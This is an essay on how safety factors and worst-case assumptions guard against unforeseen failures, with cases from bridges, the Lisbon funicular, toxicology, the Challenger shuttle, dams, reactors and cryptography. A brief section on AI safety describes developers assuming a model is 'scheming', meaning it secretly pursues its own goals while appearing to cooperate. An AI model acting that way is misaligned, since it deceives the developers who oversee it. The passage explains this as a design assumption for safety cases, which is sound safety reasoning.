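# Worst-case assumptions and safety factors as protection against unknown failures

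## What safety factors and worst-case assumptions are

A safety factor is a number by which engineers multiply or divide a best estimate before they judge a design against it. A worst-case assumption is a stated bad condition that a design must survive, regardless of its estimated likelihood. Designers use both because they never know everything that will happen to what they build. Bridges, passenger lifts, aircraft, nuclear reactors and banks usually rely on a mixture of the two, and AI developers have begun to reason in the same ways about what their models might do.

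### One cable, two designs

Suppose a lift hangs from a single steel cable. The designer starts with a best estimate of the heaviest load the cable will carry, meaning the most likely value with no deliberate pessimism. If that estimate is 20,000 pounds, a safety factor of 2 means the cable has to hold 40,000. In *Factors of safety*, the engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025) starts from the rope's strength instead. A common one-inch wire rope breaks at 103,400 pounds, so under a 20,000-pound load its ratio of strength to load is 5.17, well above the required 2.

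Now suppose the designer instead assumes that the cable has broken, without asking how likely that is. The designer must then find another way to stop the car, perhaps a brake that grips the guide rails as soon as the cable goes slack. The figure of 103,400 pounds no longer matters, because a broken cable has no strength, and the design depends on whether the brake can hold a full car that has already started to fall. The designer will probably put a safety factor on the brake, so the elevator will use both methods. Other worst-case assumptions involve an extreme load or an opponent rather than a broken part.

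A safety factor can closely resemble a worst-case assumption. *The steam engine*, a treatise on steam power for ships, factories and railways, recommends sizing an engine's parts for double the load on the safety valve, since the valve may be out of order. This is a safety factor of 2 chosen with one particular fault in mind. A designer who took that fault as a worst case would assume that the valve had jammed shut. Pressure would then keep rising for as long as the fire burned, past two and then three times the valve load, and the boiler would need a second valve more than thicker iron.

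Some fields keep a fixed amount in reserve instead of using a ratio. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives the example of aircraft, which controllers keep a minimum distance apart. A factor would be useless there because collision happens at a distance of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Engineers often call such a reserve a safety margin, but "additive margin" is clearer. For the lift cable, an additive margin of 20,000 pounds and a factor of 2 both require a strength of 40,000 pounds when the load is 20,000 pounds. At a load of 100,000 pounds, the margin requires a strength of 120,000 pounds and the factor requires 200,000. A factor makes sense if errors grow with the load, and an additive margin makes sense if they stay about the same size.

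### The Glória funicular

Lisbon's Glória funicular had both defences on paper. Its two cabins sit at opposite ends of one cable, which runs round a wheel at the top of a steep street so that each cabin balances the other. On 3 September 2025 the cable came away from the upper cabin, which ran downhill, left the rails at a bend and hit a building, killing sixteen people.

GPIAAF, Portugal's accident investigation bureau, issued the first technical account, its *Nota Informativa* (2025), three days later. The cable had a breaking load of about 662 kilonewtons. On the street's average slope of 18 percent, a 14-tonne cabin carrying three tonnes of people pulls on the cable with a force of roughly 30 kilonewtons, so the safety factor against simple overload was about 20. This rough estimate from the bureau's figures ignores jerks and steeper stretches. The operator also believed that the cable's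 permitted life of 600 days included a significant safety factor, but the cable failed after 337 days.

The system's designers had also considered the loss of the cable. If it failed, a mechanism in each cabin was supposed to apply the air brake at full force, and a device at the top wheel was supposed to cut the power, which would also apply the brake. The power cut worked, and the driver applied the air brake and the hand brake almost at once, but the cabin kept accelerating. GPIAAF found that the brakes could not stop a moving cabin without the weight of the other one to balance it. The designers had assumed the right worst case, but such an assumption protects people only if the design can survive that case, and these brakes were too weak. According to the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*, the investigators wrote in their preliminary report that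 nobody had tested the emergency brake beforehand, and they advised a review of whether the brakes on such lines can stop the carriages if the cable fails.

It is not yet known why the cable failed. It was not certified for carrying passengers, the BBC reported, but the same type had run on the line for 601 days without incident, and the investigators were certain that other factors had contributed. The preliminary report, quoted in Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*, describes strands that broke gradually in a spot that inspectors could not see without dismantling the fixing. External auditors have since confirmed that cables on Lisbon's historic lifts did not meet requirements, according to RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026). The final report is due by the end of March 2027, according to Executive Digest's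 *Acidente/Elevador* (2026).

### Where the explicit factor came from

Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, mostly without putting a number on it, and engineers began using numerical factors in the railway era. Hansson, citing the Oxford English Dictionary, traces the term "factor of safety" to the Scottish engineer Rankine's 1858 textbook *A Manual of Applied Mechanics*, which has an article on "Factors of Safety". In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

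The idea later spread beyond structures. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed in 1954 that the limit for a food additive be set by dividing the dose per kilogram that does animals no harm by 100. Regulators still use this figure. They now tend to explain it as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by another factor of 10 for the differences among people, but that explanation came after the number was chosen.

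How big should a factor be? For most of history the answer was experience, as Dr. Drang says. A textbook guide from Oxford University Press (2018) lists what the experience has to weigh: how uncertain the load and strength are, how bad a failure would be, and what a larger factor costs. From the 1960s onward structural engineers tried to put the choice on a firmer footing by measuring the uncertainties, and they split the single factor in two. American practice now multiplies a building's own weight by 1.2 and its changeable load, such as people and furniture, by 1.6, and it multiplies the calculated bending strength of a steel beam by 0.90. Suppose an office floor weighs 50 pounds per square foot and the standard load on it is another 50. The beams must then satisfy

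0.90 × strength ≥ (1.2 × 50) + (1.6 × 50) = 140,

which works out at a strength of about 156 pounds per square foot against an expected 100. The old-style factor is still in there, at about 1.56. The weight of the floor gets the smaller multiplier because engineers know it better.

### Four kinds of ignorance

A designer can be ignorant in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

Some things naturally vary. Two lengths of rope from the same factory break at slightly different loads, and one carful of passengers weighs more than the next. Testing more ropes shows how much they vary but doesn't reduce the variation.

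A designer can also put a wrong number into the right formula, perhaps because the average strength came from a few test pieces. More data would correct that error, but a wrong theory is harder to catch. If the designer calculates the effect of a steady pull when the real damage comes from bending the rope over a wheel thousands of times, steady-pull tests will keep confirming the wrong calculation, however many are run.

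Finally, the analysis may omit a failure mode, which is a particular way a system can fail, such as overload, fatigue or a bolt working loose. A failure mode is unknown if the designers have not identified it and so have not analysed it. Dr. Drang treats a weight on a rope as having basically one failure mode, which is reasonable for a first example, but the Lisbon cable failed at its fixing. He also gives two larger examples of missed failure modes. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which collapsed in the wind in 1940, did not understand the load, and the builders of the Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War, did not understand how their steel could crack in a brittle way. He blames the whole profession for both, which seems fair because other engineers had not identified these failure modes either.

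Nuclear regulators divide uncertainty in nearly the same way. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) wrote *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It covers probabilistic risk assessment, a method that models the accident sequences a reactor might suffer and estimates how often each would occur. They call random variation aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and they split the epistemic kind into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. They admit that the line between a wrong parameter and a wrong model can blur. Their model uncertainty is a less serious problem than a wrong theory, because it covers cases in which several models compete and none is clearly more correct. An analyst can run the competing models and see whether the answer changes, but this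 doesn't help if all of them are wrong.

Their guidance on completeness bears most directly on unknown failures. Some gaps in an analysis are known. For example, a plant's owners may not have modelled earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The analyst can then extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which shows that the missing item would matter little even under severe assumptions. But nobody can bound a gap they don't know about, and Drouin and colleagues say that no analysis is enough for unrecognised failure modes, whether it uses probabilities or fixed assumptions. For those, they rely on safety margins, defence in depth (several barriers, so that one can fail without disaster) and monitoring of the plant's performance.

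### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists have an older distinction that cuts across these four. As Hansson explains it, a person decides under risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as in roulette, and under uncertainty when they are unknown or known too imprecisely, as in choosing between two dinner parties. Uncertainty also covers cases in which the possible outcomes themselves are unknown, which includes unknown failure modes.

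Natural variation comes closest to a risk with known probabilities, but even its probabilities are unreliable where they are most needed. Hansson points out that engineers often cannot tell from strength tests which of two standard bell-like curves, the gamma or the lognormal, their material follows. The choice hardly matters near the average, but the two curves can give very different probabilities for the rare weak specimens that cause collapses. The chance that a theory is wrong is even harder to quantify, since it is hard to see how a calculation could include a sensible correction for the chance that the calculation itself is mistaken.

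Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, with disastrous results. In effect, the engineer assumes that the ship has sunk, without specifying the cause. But the same reasoning could justify any precaution at any price, and Hansson's example includes no rule for where to stop.

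He similarly claims that engineers use safety factors against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability as well as those that can. Standard accounts of structural mechanics list possibly unknown failure mechanisms among the five things a safety factor is meant to cover. Safety factors may offer some protection against such mechanisms, but the Lisbon cable failed despite a factor of about 20 against overload.

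### The vocabulary of AI safety

AI developers face the same choice with much less to measure. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, run capability evaluations. These test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer network. The score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model to perform as well as it can, and too little effort gives a score that is too low. One response is to treat the score as a best estimate and add a margin to it.

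The other approach is to assume the worst about the model's conduct. A scheming model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate with its developers. A developer can assume that a model is scheming, even without evidence, and ask whether the safeguards would hold. Either approach can be used in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

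Safety factors and worst-case assumptions both start from what the designers already had in mind, because a factor needs a quantity to multiply and someone has to think of an assumption and state it. This raises the question of which of them still works when nobody anticipated the failure.

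## What a safety factor protects against and what it leaves out

Engineers have long held that a safety factor helps even against failures they did not think of. The standard accounts of structural mechanics that Hansson summarises list five things a factor should make up for: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, such as a design error. For the lift cable, these might be an overcrowded car, a bad batch of steel, a formula that ignores bending, a fixing that works loose, and a misplaced decimal point.

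Engineers can often use measurements to estimate probabilities for the loads and the material. Hansson argues that they can't do this for the other three, because those are all mistakes in the theory or its application, and any calculation of the chance of failure relies on the same theory. Suppose a designer calculates that a bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory is badly wrong, in which case the chance of collapse is one in ten. The real risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the last two probabilities, which the designer had to guess.

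Some engineers have wanted to drop the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the ratio of strength to load as a statistical distribution, and argues that the probability of failure should replace any single figure for it. This is persuasive for loads and materials, since a factor of 2 is safer on a uniform steel cable than on a rope whose strength varies widely. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic risk assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge how effective safety measures are, but in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. They think safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

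That explains why a probability can't replace a safety factor, but it doesn't show that the factor protects against unknown failures. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European structural codes were being introduced, thought that too much emphasis on partial safety factors (the separate multipliers for loads and strengths) disguised the real risk of failure. In their view, adjusting the multipliers mainly affects cost and everyday performance, and the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction.

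Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism of failure, so a part may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue. Dr. Drang counts four ways a plain horizontal beam can fail, each with its own factor. Engineers can't calculate a factor for a failure mode they haven't identified. If a factor helps against an unknown failure mode, it must be because strength provided for one purpose happens to serve another.

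### When spare capacity covers an unknown failure

The argument that it does help has three premises:

- The unknown failure mode draws on the same capacity that the factor enlarges.
- The designer's estimate is wrong by less than the factor.
- Nobody chooses the estimate against the designer.

Take a lift cable with an estimated load *L* and a factor *k*, so that its strength is *k* × *L*. Unforeseen effects multiply the load by *a* and divide the strength by *b*. The cable holds as long as

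*a* × *b* < *k*,

and the causes of *a* and *b* make no difference. With a factor of 5, the cable survives a load half as large again as expected (*a* = 1.5) together with corrosion that has halved its strength (*b* = 2), because the product is only 3. A further surprise that doubled the load would bring the product to 6 and break the cable. If the danger is that the brake sticks or the car catches fire, *k* doesn't appear in the calculation at all.

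### Two suspension bridges

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. Its deck had moved up and down in the wind since construction. That morning, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022), the wind reached 42 miles per hour and the motion changed from a wave to a twist, tilting the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water.

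Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, their report to the federal government, that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces (steady pushes or pulls) that designers usually considered, including wind. They blamed the failure on oscillations made possible by the bridge's extraordinary flexibility, and warned that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones.

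WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* gives the now usual explanation, though experts still dispute parts of it. The deck was only 8 feet deep, about 1/350 of the main span's length, and its width was only 1/72 of that length. Wind breaking away from the solid girder at the edge formed vortices that twisted the deck slightly. The deck sprang back in time with the vortices, which pushed it further, until the twisting itself generated the forces that kept it going. Engineers call this torsional flutter. A designer can make a bridge stronger than a known steady load requires, but in flutter the load grows with the movement. Stronger cables on an equally flexible deck would probably have let it twist further before something broke. The bridge needed more stiffness against twisting and more damping (the ability to absorb vibration energy), and a safety factor on static strength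 did not guarantee either.

A larger safety margin would probably have saved the bridge. Clark Eldridge's original design had a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, and WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers who have studied it believe it would still be standing. Engineers of the time thought that such trusses mainly prevented sideways movement from traffic and temperature, so the extra depth would have protected the bridge partly by accident. But a designer who trusts the theory will tend to remove accidental surplus first, because it serves no purpose in the calculations. According to *Unusual Design Problems*, an article on the replacement bridge, low expected toll income called for extreme economy, and Eldridge later said that the designers had recommended the solid girders as both practical and cheaper.

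The failure mode wasn't new, either. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, an engineering professor at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and found that wind had caused similar trouble before. The profession had forgotten it. Whether the failure mode was forgotten or unknown made little difference to the protection a safety factor could give, since the designers hadn't analysed it.

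Spare strength absorbed an unforeseen fault in the Brooklyn Bridge. Its chief engineer, Washington Roebling, designed the main cables to have six times the strength they needed. The wire came from a Brooklyn manufacturer, J. Lloyd Haigh, whom Roebling distrusted from the start. *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016) describes how Haigh swapped wire that had passed inspection for rejected wire, which he delivered to the bridge, and then submitted the good wire for testing again. By the time Roebling's men uncovered the fraud in the summer of 1878, the cables contained as much as 221 tons of rejected wire, and nobody could take it out.

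Roebling told the trustees that the cables still had a margin of at least five, and he had Haigh supply another 150 wires for each cable free of charge. His figure looks reasonable. The rejected wire, which is still in the cables, made up only 6.5 percent of the 3,400 tons they needed. Even if it had no strength, it would have reduced a factor of 6 to about 5.6. If all of it had gone into one of the four cables, that cable would have lost about a quarter of its strength and kept a factor of about 4.4. Sayenga (2018), in *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment*, reports that Roebling thought the factor existed for exactly this sort of unanticipated problem.

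Weak wire reduces the pull a cable can bear, and Roebling had applied his safety factor of six to that capacity. If the fault had been in the stone towers, for which STRUCTURE magazine gives a factor of only 2½, the cables' factor of six would not have helped. So a safety factor can protect against an unanalysed cause of failure, provided the cause does its damage through a quantity included in the analysis.

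### The toxicologist's factor of 100

Toxicologists use safety factors as routinely as engineers do, although *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no sign of earlier communication between the two disciplines. Toxicology provides the best test of whether an estimate is wrong by less than the safety factor, because the true answer later became known for some chemicals.

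Consider the sweetener aspartame. In a two-year study, rats ate 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day without observable harm. The international expert committee on food additives, JECFA, divided that dose by the usual 10 for species and 10 for individuals:

4,000 ÷ (10 × 10) = 40 milligrams per kilogram per day.

For a 70-kilogram adult, this is 2,800 milligrams a day. JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2023) reaffirmed the limit and estimated that heavy consumers take in up to 12 milligrams per kilogram a day as adults and up to 20 as children. The real margin may be larger than 100, since 4,000 milligrams per kilogram was the highest dose the researchers tried.

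*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), the European Food Safety Authority's latest guidance, splits each factor of 10 into two smaller factors that are multiplied together. The factor for species combines 4.0 for differences in how bodies absorb and clear a substance with 2.5 for differences in how strongly tissues react to it. The factor for individuals uses 3.16 for each of these two kinds of difference. If experiments showed that people clear a chemical exactly as rats do, the 4.0 would become 1 and the total would fall from 100 to 25. Bennekou and colleagues also want an international group to re-examine the basis of the 100.

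Toxicologists have one advantage over bridge designers. Toxic effects generally depend on the dose, so a lower limit reduces many of them at once, including effects that nobody has noticed. The hormone drug danazol, for example, can masculinise a female fetus in humans, an effect that apparently did not turn up in rats or rabbits. *Assessment of the adequacy of the 10-fold uncertainty factor* (2013), prepared for Britain's advisory committee on chemicals, the Committee on Toxicity, gives the lowest dose that harmed fetuses as 60 milligrams per kilogram in rabbits and 3.3 in humans. Dividing the rabbit dose by 10 gives 6, which is too much for people, but dividing it by the full factor of 100 gives 0.6, well below the known harmful dose. The full factor would therefore have protected against an effect that the animal tests did not reveal.

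A safety factor of 100 applied to rat data would not have protected against thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe limb malformations when pregnant women took it. The lowest harmful dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats, 25 in rabbits and 0.42 in humans. Dividing the rabbit figure by 10 to allow for differences between species would have given a limit of 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, six times the dose that harmed human fetuses. The full factor of 100 would have given 0.25 from the rabbit figure, slightly below the harmful human dose, but 0.5 from the rat figure, which is above it. For misoprostol, a drug that makes the womb contract, the lowest harmful dose in rats was about 149 times that in humans, so a factor of 100 would again have been too small. Toxicologists have often divided by a further 3 when a study found a harmful dose but no harmless one. The resulting factor of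 300 would have put the rat-based limits for both drugs below the harmful human doses, but only by a factor of between 2 and 3.

The comparison covered 19 substances with clear results from oral doses in both rats and rabbits, and the factor of 10 for species was adequate for 11 of them. This result probably understates how well the factor works, because the researchers started from a list of chemicals already known to harm human fetuses. Some of the human figures also came from individual case reports, which may describe unusually sensitive people, and a separate factor for differences between people is supposed to cover them.

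A better estimate of the harmful dose would have done more to prevent these failures than a larger safety factor. Rhesus monkeys suffered limb malformations from thalidomide at 0.625 milligrams per kilogram, only 1.5 times the human dose, and dividing that figure by 10 would have given ample protection. But food regulators don't routinely test chemicals on monkeys, and before the disaster a toxicologist would have needed some reason to think that rats and rabbits were poor guides to the drug's effects in humans.

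The factor has also lost some of its original purposes. When JECFA adopted it in the 1950s, the 100 was also supposed to allow for disease, errors in estimating what people eat and the possibility that additives reinforce one another, among other things. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) found that by the early 1980s regulators had assigned the whole 100 to differences between species and between individuals, and no longer counted mixtures. The scientist who later proposed splitting the tens chose values that still multiplied to 100, so that nobody would have to reassess every chemical. The paper concludes that the factor represents an adequate case, not the worst one. If ordinary differences between rats and people can use up the whole factor, it may leave no margin for unexpected hazards.

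### When somebody wants a favourable number

Haigh deliberately made his wire look stronger than it was, a problem that does not arise from the material itself. Because of his fraud, Roebling's tests revealed the strength of the samples but very little about the cables. The safety factor of six was enough because Haigh wanted money, not a collapse, and because the inspectors noticed that the pile of rejected wire never grew. The factor itself would not have stopped him from replacing more of the good wire.

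A person can distort an estimate without being dishonest. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, describes how NASA dropped a factor of 2 from its certification of the main engines. NASA's rule, borrowed from civil aviation, had been to certify a running time only if two samples each ran twice that long without failure. Then turbine blades in the fuel pumps began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the limit. Applying the same factor of 2 would have given a limit of about 690 seconds.

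When someone objected that the factor of 2 was gone, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, so a limit of 1,900 seconds preserved it. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds. NASA then counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman observed that it was important to keep the limit high, since *Challenger* was due to finish its flight with one engine very close to it. The engines worked perfectly that day, but by then the factor of 2 was only nominal. Banks have a similar incentive to report low risks when doing so lets them hold less capital.

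One remedy is to have the estimate made by someone who doesn't benefit from it and to define failure beforehand. The Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack in a blade as a failure, and because a cracked blade can run for some time before it breaks, the true factor was greater than 2. Such rules work fairly well against optimism and schedule pressure, but less well against an opponent who knows the factor and can respond to it. A safe that resists drilling for two hours will stop a burglar who has planned for one hour, but not one who has read the specification and allowed enough time. People who mean no harm can also use up a margin. According to research that Hansson cites, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

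### Feynman on the O-rings

Feynman criticized the use of a safety factor for the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. The gas had eroded some of the rings on several flights and had blown past them on some. Officials considering whether *Challenger* was fit to fly looked at an earlier flight on which the erosion had reached one-third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so the officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

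Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term "safety factor". Suppose engineers build a bridge to carry a certain load, and under that load a crack runs a third of the way through a beam. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, and he says there was no safety factor. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so the design estimate for erosion was zero and, as with the distance between aircraft, there was nothing for a factor to multiply. Officials had replaced that estimate with the damage from one flight and then measured how much rubber was left.

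This would have been acceptable if the damage from one flight had been a good guide to the next, but erosion varied among flights and joints for reasons nobody understood. NASA had a formula for erosion, but analysts had fitted it to the data without a physical explanation, and some observations were twice as high as the fitted curve. The gas leaks also showed that a ring might fail with only partial erosion, or none, so safety did not depend only on how much rubber remained.

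The officials had a partial defence. Feynman himself writes that a safety factor allows for unknown extra loads and unexpected flaws, and Roebling also calculated the strength remaining after a bad surprise and declared it enough. But a part's survival is evidence of spare capacity only when somebody can explain why the damage stopped where it did. Roebling knew what had happened to his wire and could put an upper limit on the amount of bad wire. He added new wire and told the trustees that the cables were safe provided nothing further took place. The shuttle officials did not know what caused the erosion and had no upper limit for the next flight.

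### The need for a record of failures

The structural engineer Galambos wrote that the experience behind safety factors includes failures as well as successes. The failures are usually more informative. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength those structures have. A long run of sound bridges could mean that the factor is right, that it is wastefully large, or that the dangerous conditions haven't occurred yet. Dr. Drang describes the people who write building codes as weighing whether to keep the factor or reduce it slightly after such a run.

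In the five decades before Tacoma Narrows, no major suspension bridge failed, and designers made new ones lighter and more slender. The record gave them confidence in a theory they were applying to bridges unlike the earlier ones. Ammann, who sat on the federal inquiry, later wrote that any structure of a new magnitude brings problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, and that engineers must then rely largely on judgment.

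A new technology has no record, so its designers have to borrow a safety factor from something else or make one up. Roebling used the customary six for the Brooklyn Bridge's cables, although nobody had built cables like them out of steel wire before. Rockets had a longer history by the time of the shuttle. Feynman cites 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, or one loss in roughly 300 years of daily flights. Flight experience could not have confirmed that figure, because a run of perfect flights shows only that the failure rate is probably lower than one in the number flown. After a hundred flawless flights, the lowest rate the record could support would still have been a thousand times the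 managers' estimate.

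## Four kinds of worst-case assumption

A designer with no record of past failures can still assume that something will fail. The hard part is deciding what fails and how badly, since no design can survive everything. Every worst-case assumption therefore lets some things vary freely and holds others at an estimated value. There are four main kinds.

| Kind | What may vary freely | What the designer still estimates |
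|---|---|---|
| Largest credible event | The size of a known hazard, up to a limit | The limit |
| Cause-independent failure | Which part fails, and why | How many parts fail at once |
| Adversary | What the opponent does | The opponent's numbers and resources |
| Worst distribution | The probabilities, within a stated set | Which probabilities belong in the set |

### The largest credible event

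The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. For over 75 years engineers have designed such dams for the flood that would follow the "probable maximum precipitation", which the federal weather agency has defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. A dam that can pass that flood can also pass every smaller one. This property is called dominance, and it lets engineers do one calculation instead of thousands.

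The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains how engineers estimate the limit itself. They start with a catalogue of extreme storms and judge which of them could have happened over the dam. They then scale up each storm's rainfall, in case similar weather comes with damper air. If a storm dropped 500 millimetres of rain from air that held 50 millimetres of water, and the air at that place can hold 65, they multiply the rainfall by 1.3 to get 650 millimetres. The worst-case estimate therefore includes what the report calls a plausible engineering safety factor that lacks a solid scientific foundation.

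The catalogue of storms is also imprecise. In July 1942 a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours. That figure comes from a mason jar, because the area had no conventional gauges. Worst-case rainfall estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far from Smethport engineers think that storm could have struck.

The committee found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded some past estimates. It wants to redefine the probable maximum as a depth with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded, so somebody has to choose that chance. Rough assessments put the yearly chance of exceeding today's estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at every high-hazard dam, about two would fail catastrophically each year.

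Early reactor designers reasoned similarly about a "maximum credible accident", and reactor rules still treat natural hazards this way. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, adopted the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in 1971. The criteria require designers to consider the most severe earthquakes, floods and storms on record for the area, and to add enough margin to allow for short and inaccurate records.

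Neither the recorded maximum nor the margin protects against a failure unrelated to the hazard's size. A dam built for the largest possible flood can still fail on a dry day because water has been seeping through its foundations.

### A part that fails for any reason

Reactor designers also assume that a piece of safety equipment will fail when it is needed. Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still do its job after any one component fails. The Atomic Energy Commission defined a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, and it counted any further failures that result as part of the same single failure.

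Suppose a reactor needs a certain flow of cooling water after a pipe breaks. One pump that can supply the full flow does not meet the criterion. Two such pumps do, and so do three half-size pumps, because any two of them supply the full flow. The designer doesn't need to know whether the failed pump has a burnt-out motor, a wrongly set switch or a fault that nobody has seen before.

In *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, Basic and Vrbanic (2015) explain that designers must add the assumed failure to any damage from the accident and any faults that tests could not have detected. If steam from the broken pipe would disable one pump, the designer counts that pump as lost and then assumes that another fails, so two full-size pumps are no longer enough.

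The rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Basic and Vrbanic quote, let designers leave out the failure of a passive component, such as a pipe, if they can justify high confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the accident would not affect the component. Designers therefore still have to estimate likelihood when they decide which parts the criterion applies to. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission had not settled when to assume passive failures in fluid systems, and the *General Design Criteria* still listed the question as open in August 2026.

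British building rules apply the same idea to columns and walls. In 1968 a gas explosion in a flat at Ronan Point, a tower block in east London, blew out a load-bearing wall, and a whole corner of the building collapsed. *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), which the engineering firm Arup prepared for the British government, traces the rules that followed. From 1970, engineers designing a building of five or more storeys had to imagine removing any one structural member. The resulting collapse could reach no further than the storeys directly above and below, and could cover no more than 750 square feet or 15 percent of the floor in each storey, whichever was less.

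Suppose the missing column carried 1,000 kilonewtons and its two neighbours share the load equally. If the load moved across slowly, each neighbour would take an extra 500. A sudden loss is worse, because the floor drops before anything stops it. A load *P* that drops a distance *u* releases energy *P* × *u*, and a springy floor of stiffness *s* absorbs ½ × *s* × *u*². Setting the two equal gives

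*u* = 2*P* ÷ *s*,

which is twice the movement that the same load would cause if applied slowly. Each neighbour must therefore be able to take an extra 1,000 kilonewtons. Many design codes include this factor of 2. Arup cites studies in which the right figure was usually between 1.3 and 1.5, because real beams absorb energy as they bend permanently, but it can exceed 2 if floor slabs lift and drop back onto their supports.

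Some evidence suggests that these rules protect against causes their writers did not have in mind. When terrorists detonated large vehicle bombs in London and Manchester in the 1990s, buildings designed to these rules generally performed well, and better than older buildings. But those buildings also had minimum ties between their beams and columns, which the rules accept as an alternative to the removal calculation. Researchers agree that ties help but can't say how much, so the bombings don't show how much protection the removal calculation provides by itself.

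If losing a column would bring down too much of the building, the engineer may strengthen that column to withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals, a rounded estimate of the pressure that broke the wall at Ronan Point. This replaces the cause-independent assumption with a largest credible event. Arup warns that this usually creates a cliff edge, a point beyond which slightly worse conditions cause much worse damage, and recommends it only as a last resort.

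### An adversary

Cryptographers plan for an opponent. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a secret value each user chooses, has to stay hidden. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy knows how the cipher works, and so doesn't have to predict whether the enemy will capture a machine, bribe a clerk or work out the method from intercepted messages.

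The attacker still has to find the key, and a modern 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to try them all. That figure depends on an estimate of the attacker's computing power and on the belief that no method is faster than trying every key.

Computer engineers sometimes treat their own machines as adversaries. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease wanted computer systems to keep working when a faulty component sent conflicting information to different parts of the system. They imagined generals around a city who have to agree, by messenger, whether to attack, when some of them are traitors who may do anything they like. A faulty computer isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a design that can cope with a cunning traitor can also cope with a damaged machine that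 sends out nonsense.

One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. If the commander is in fact the traitor, Lieutenant 2 really was ordered to retreat, and he hears from Lieutenant 1 that the order was to attack. By the same reasoning, he has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

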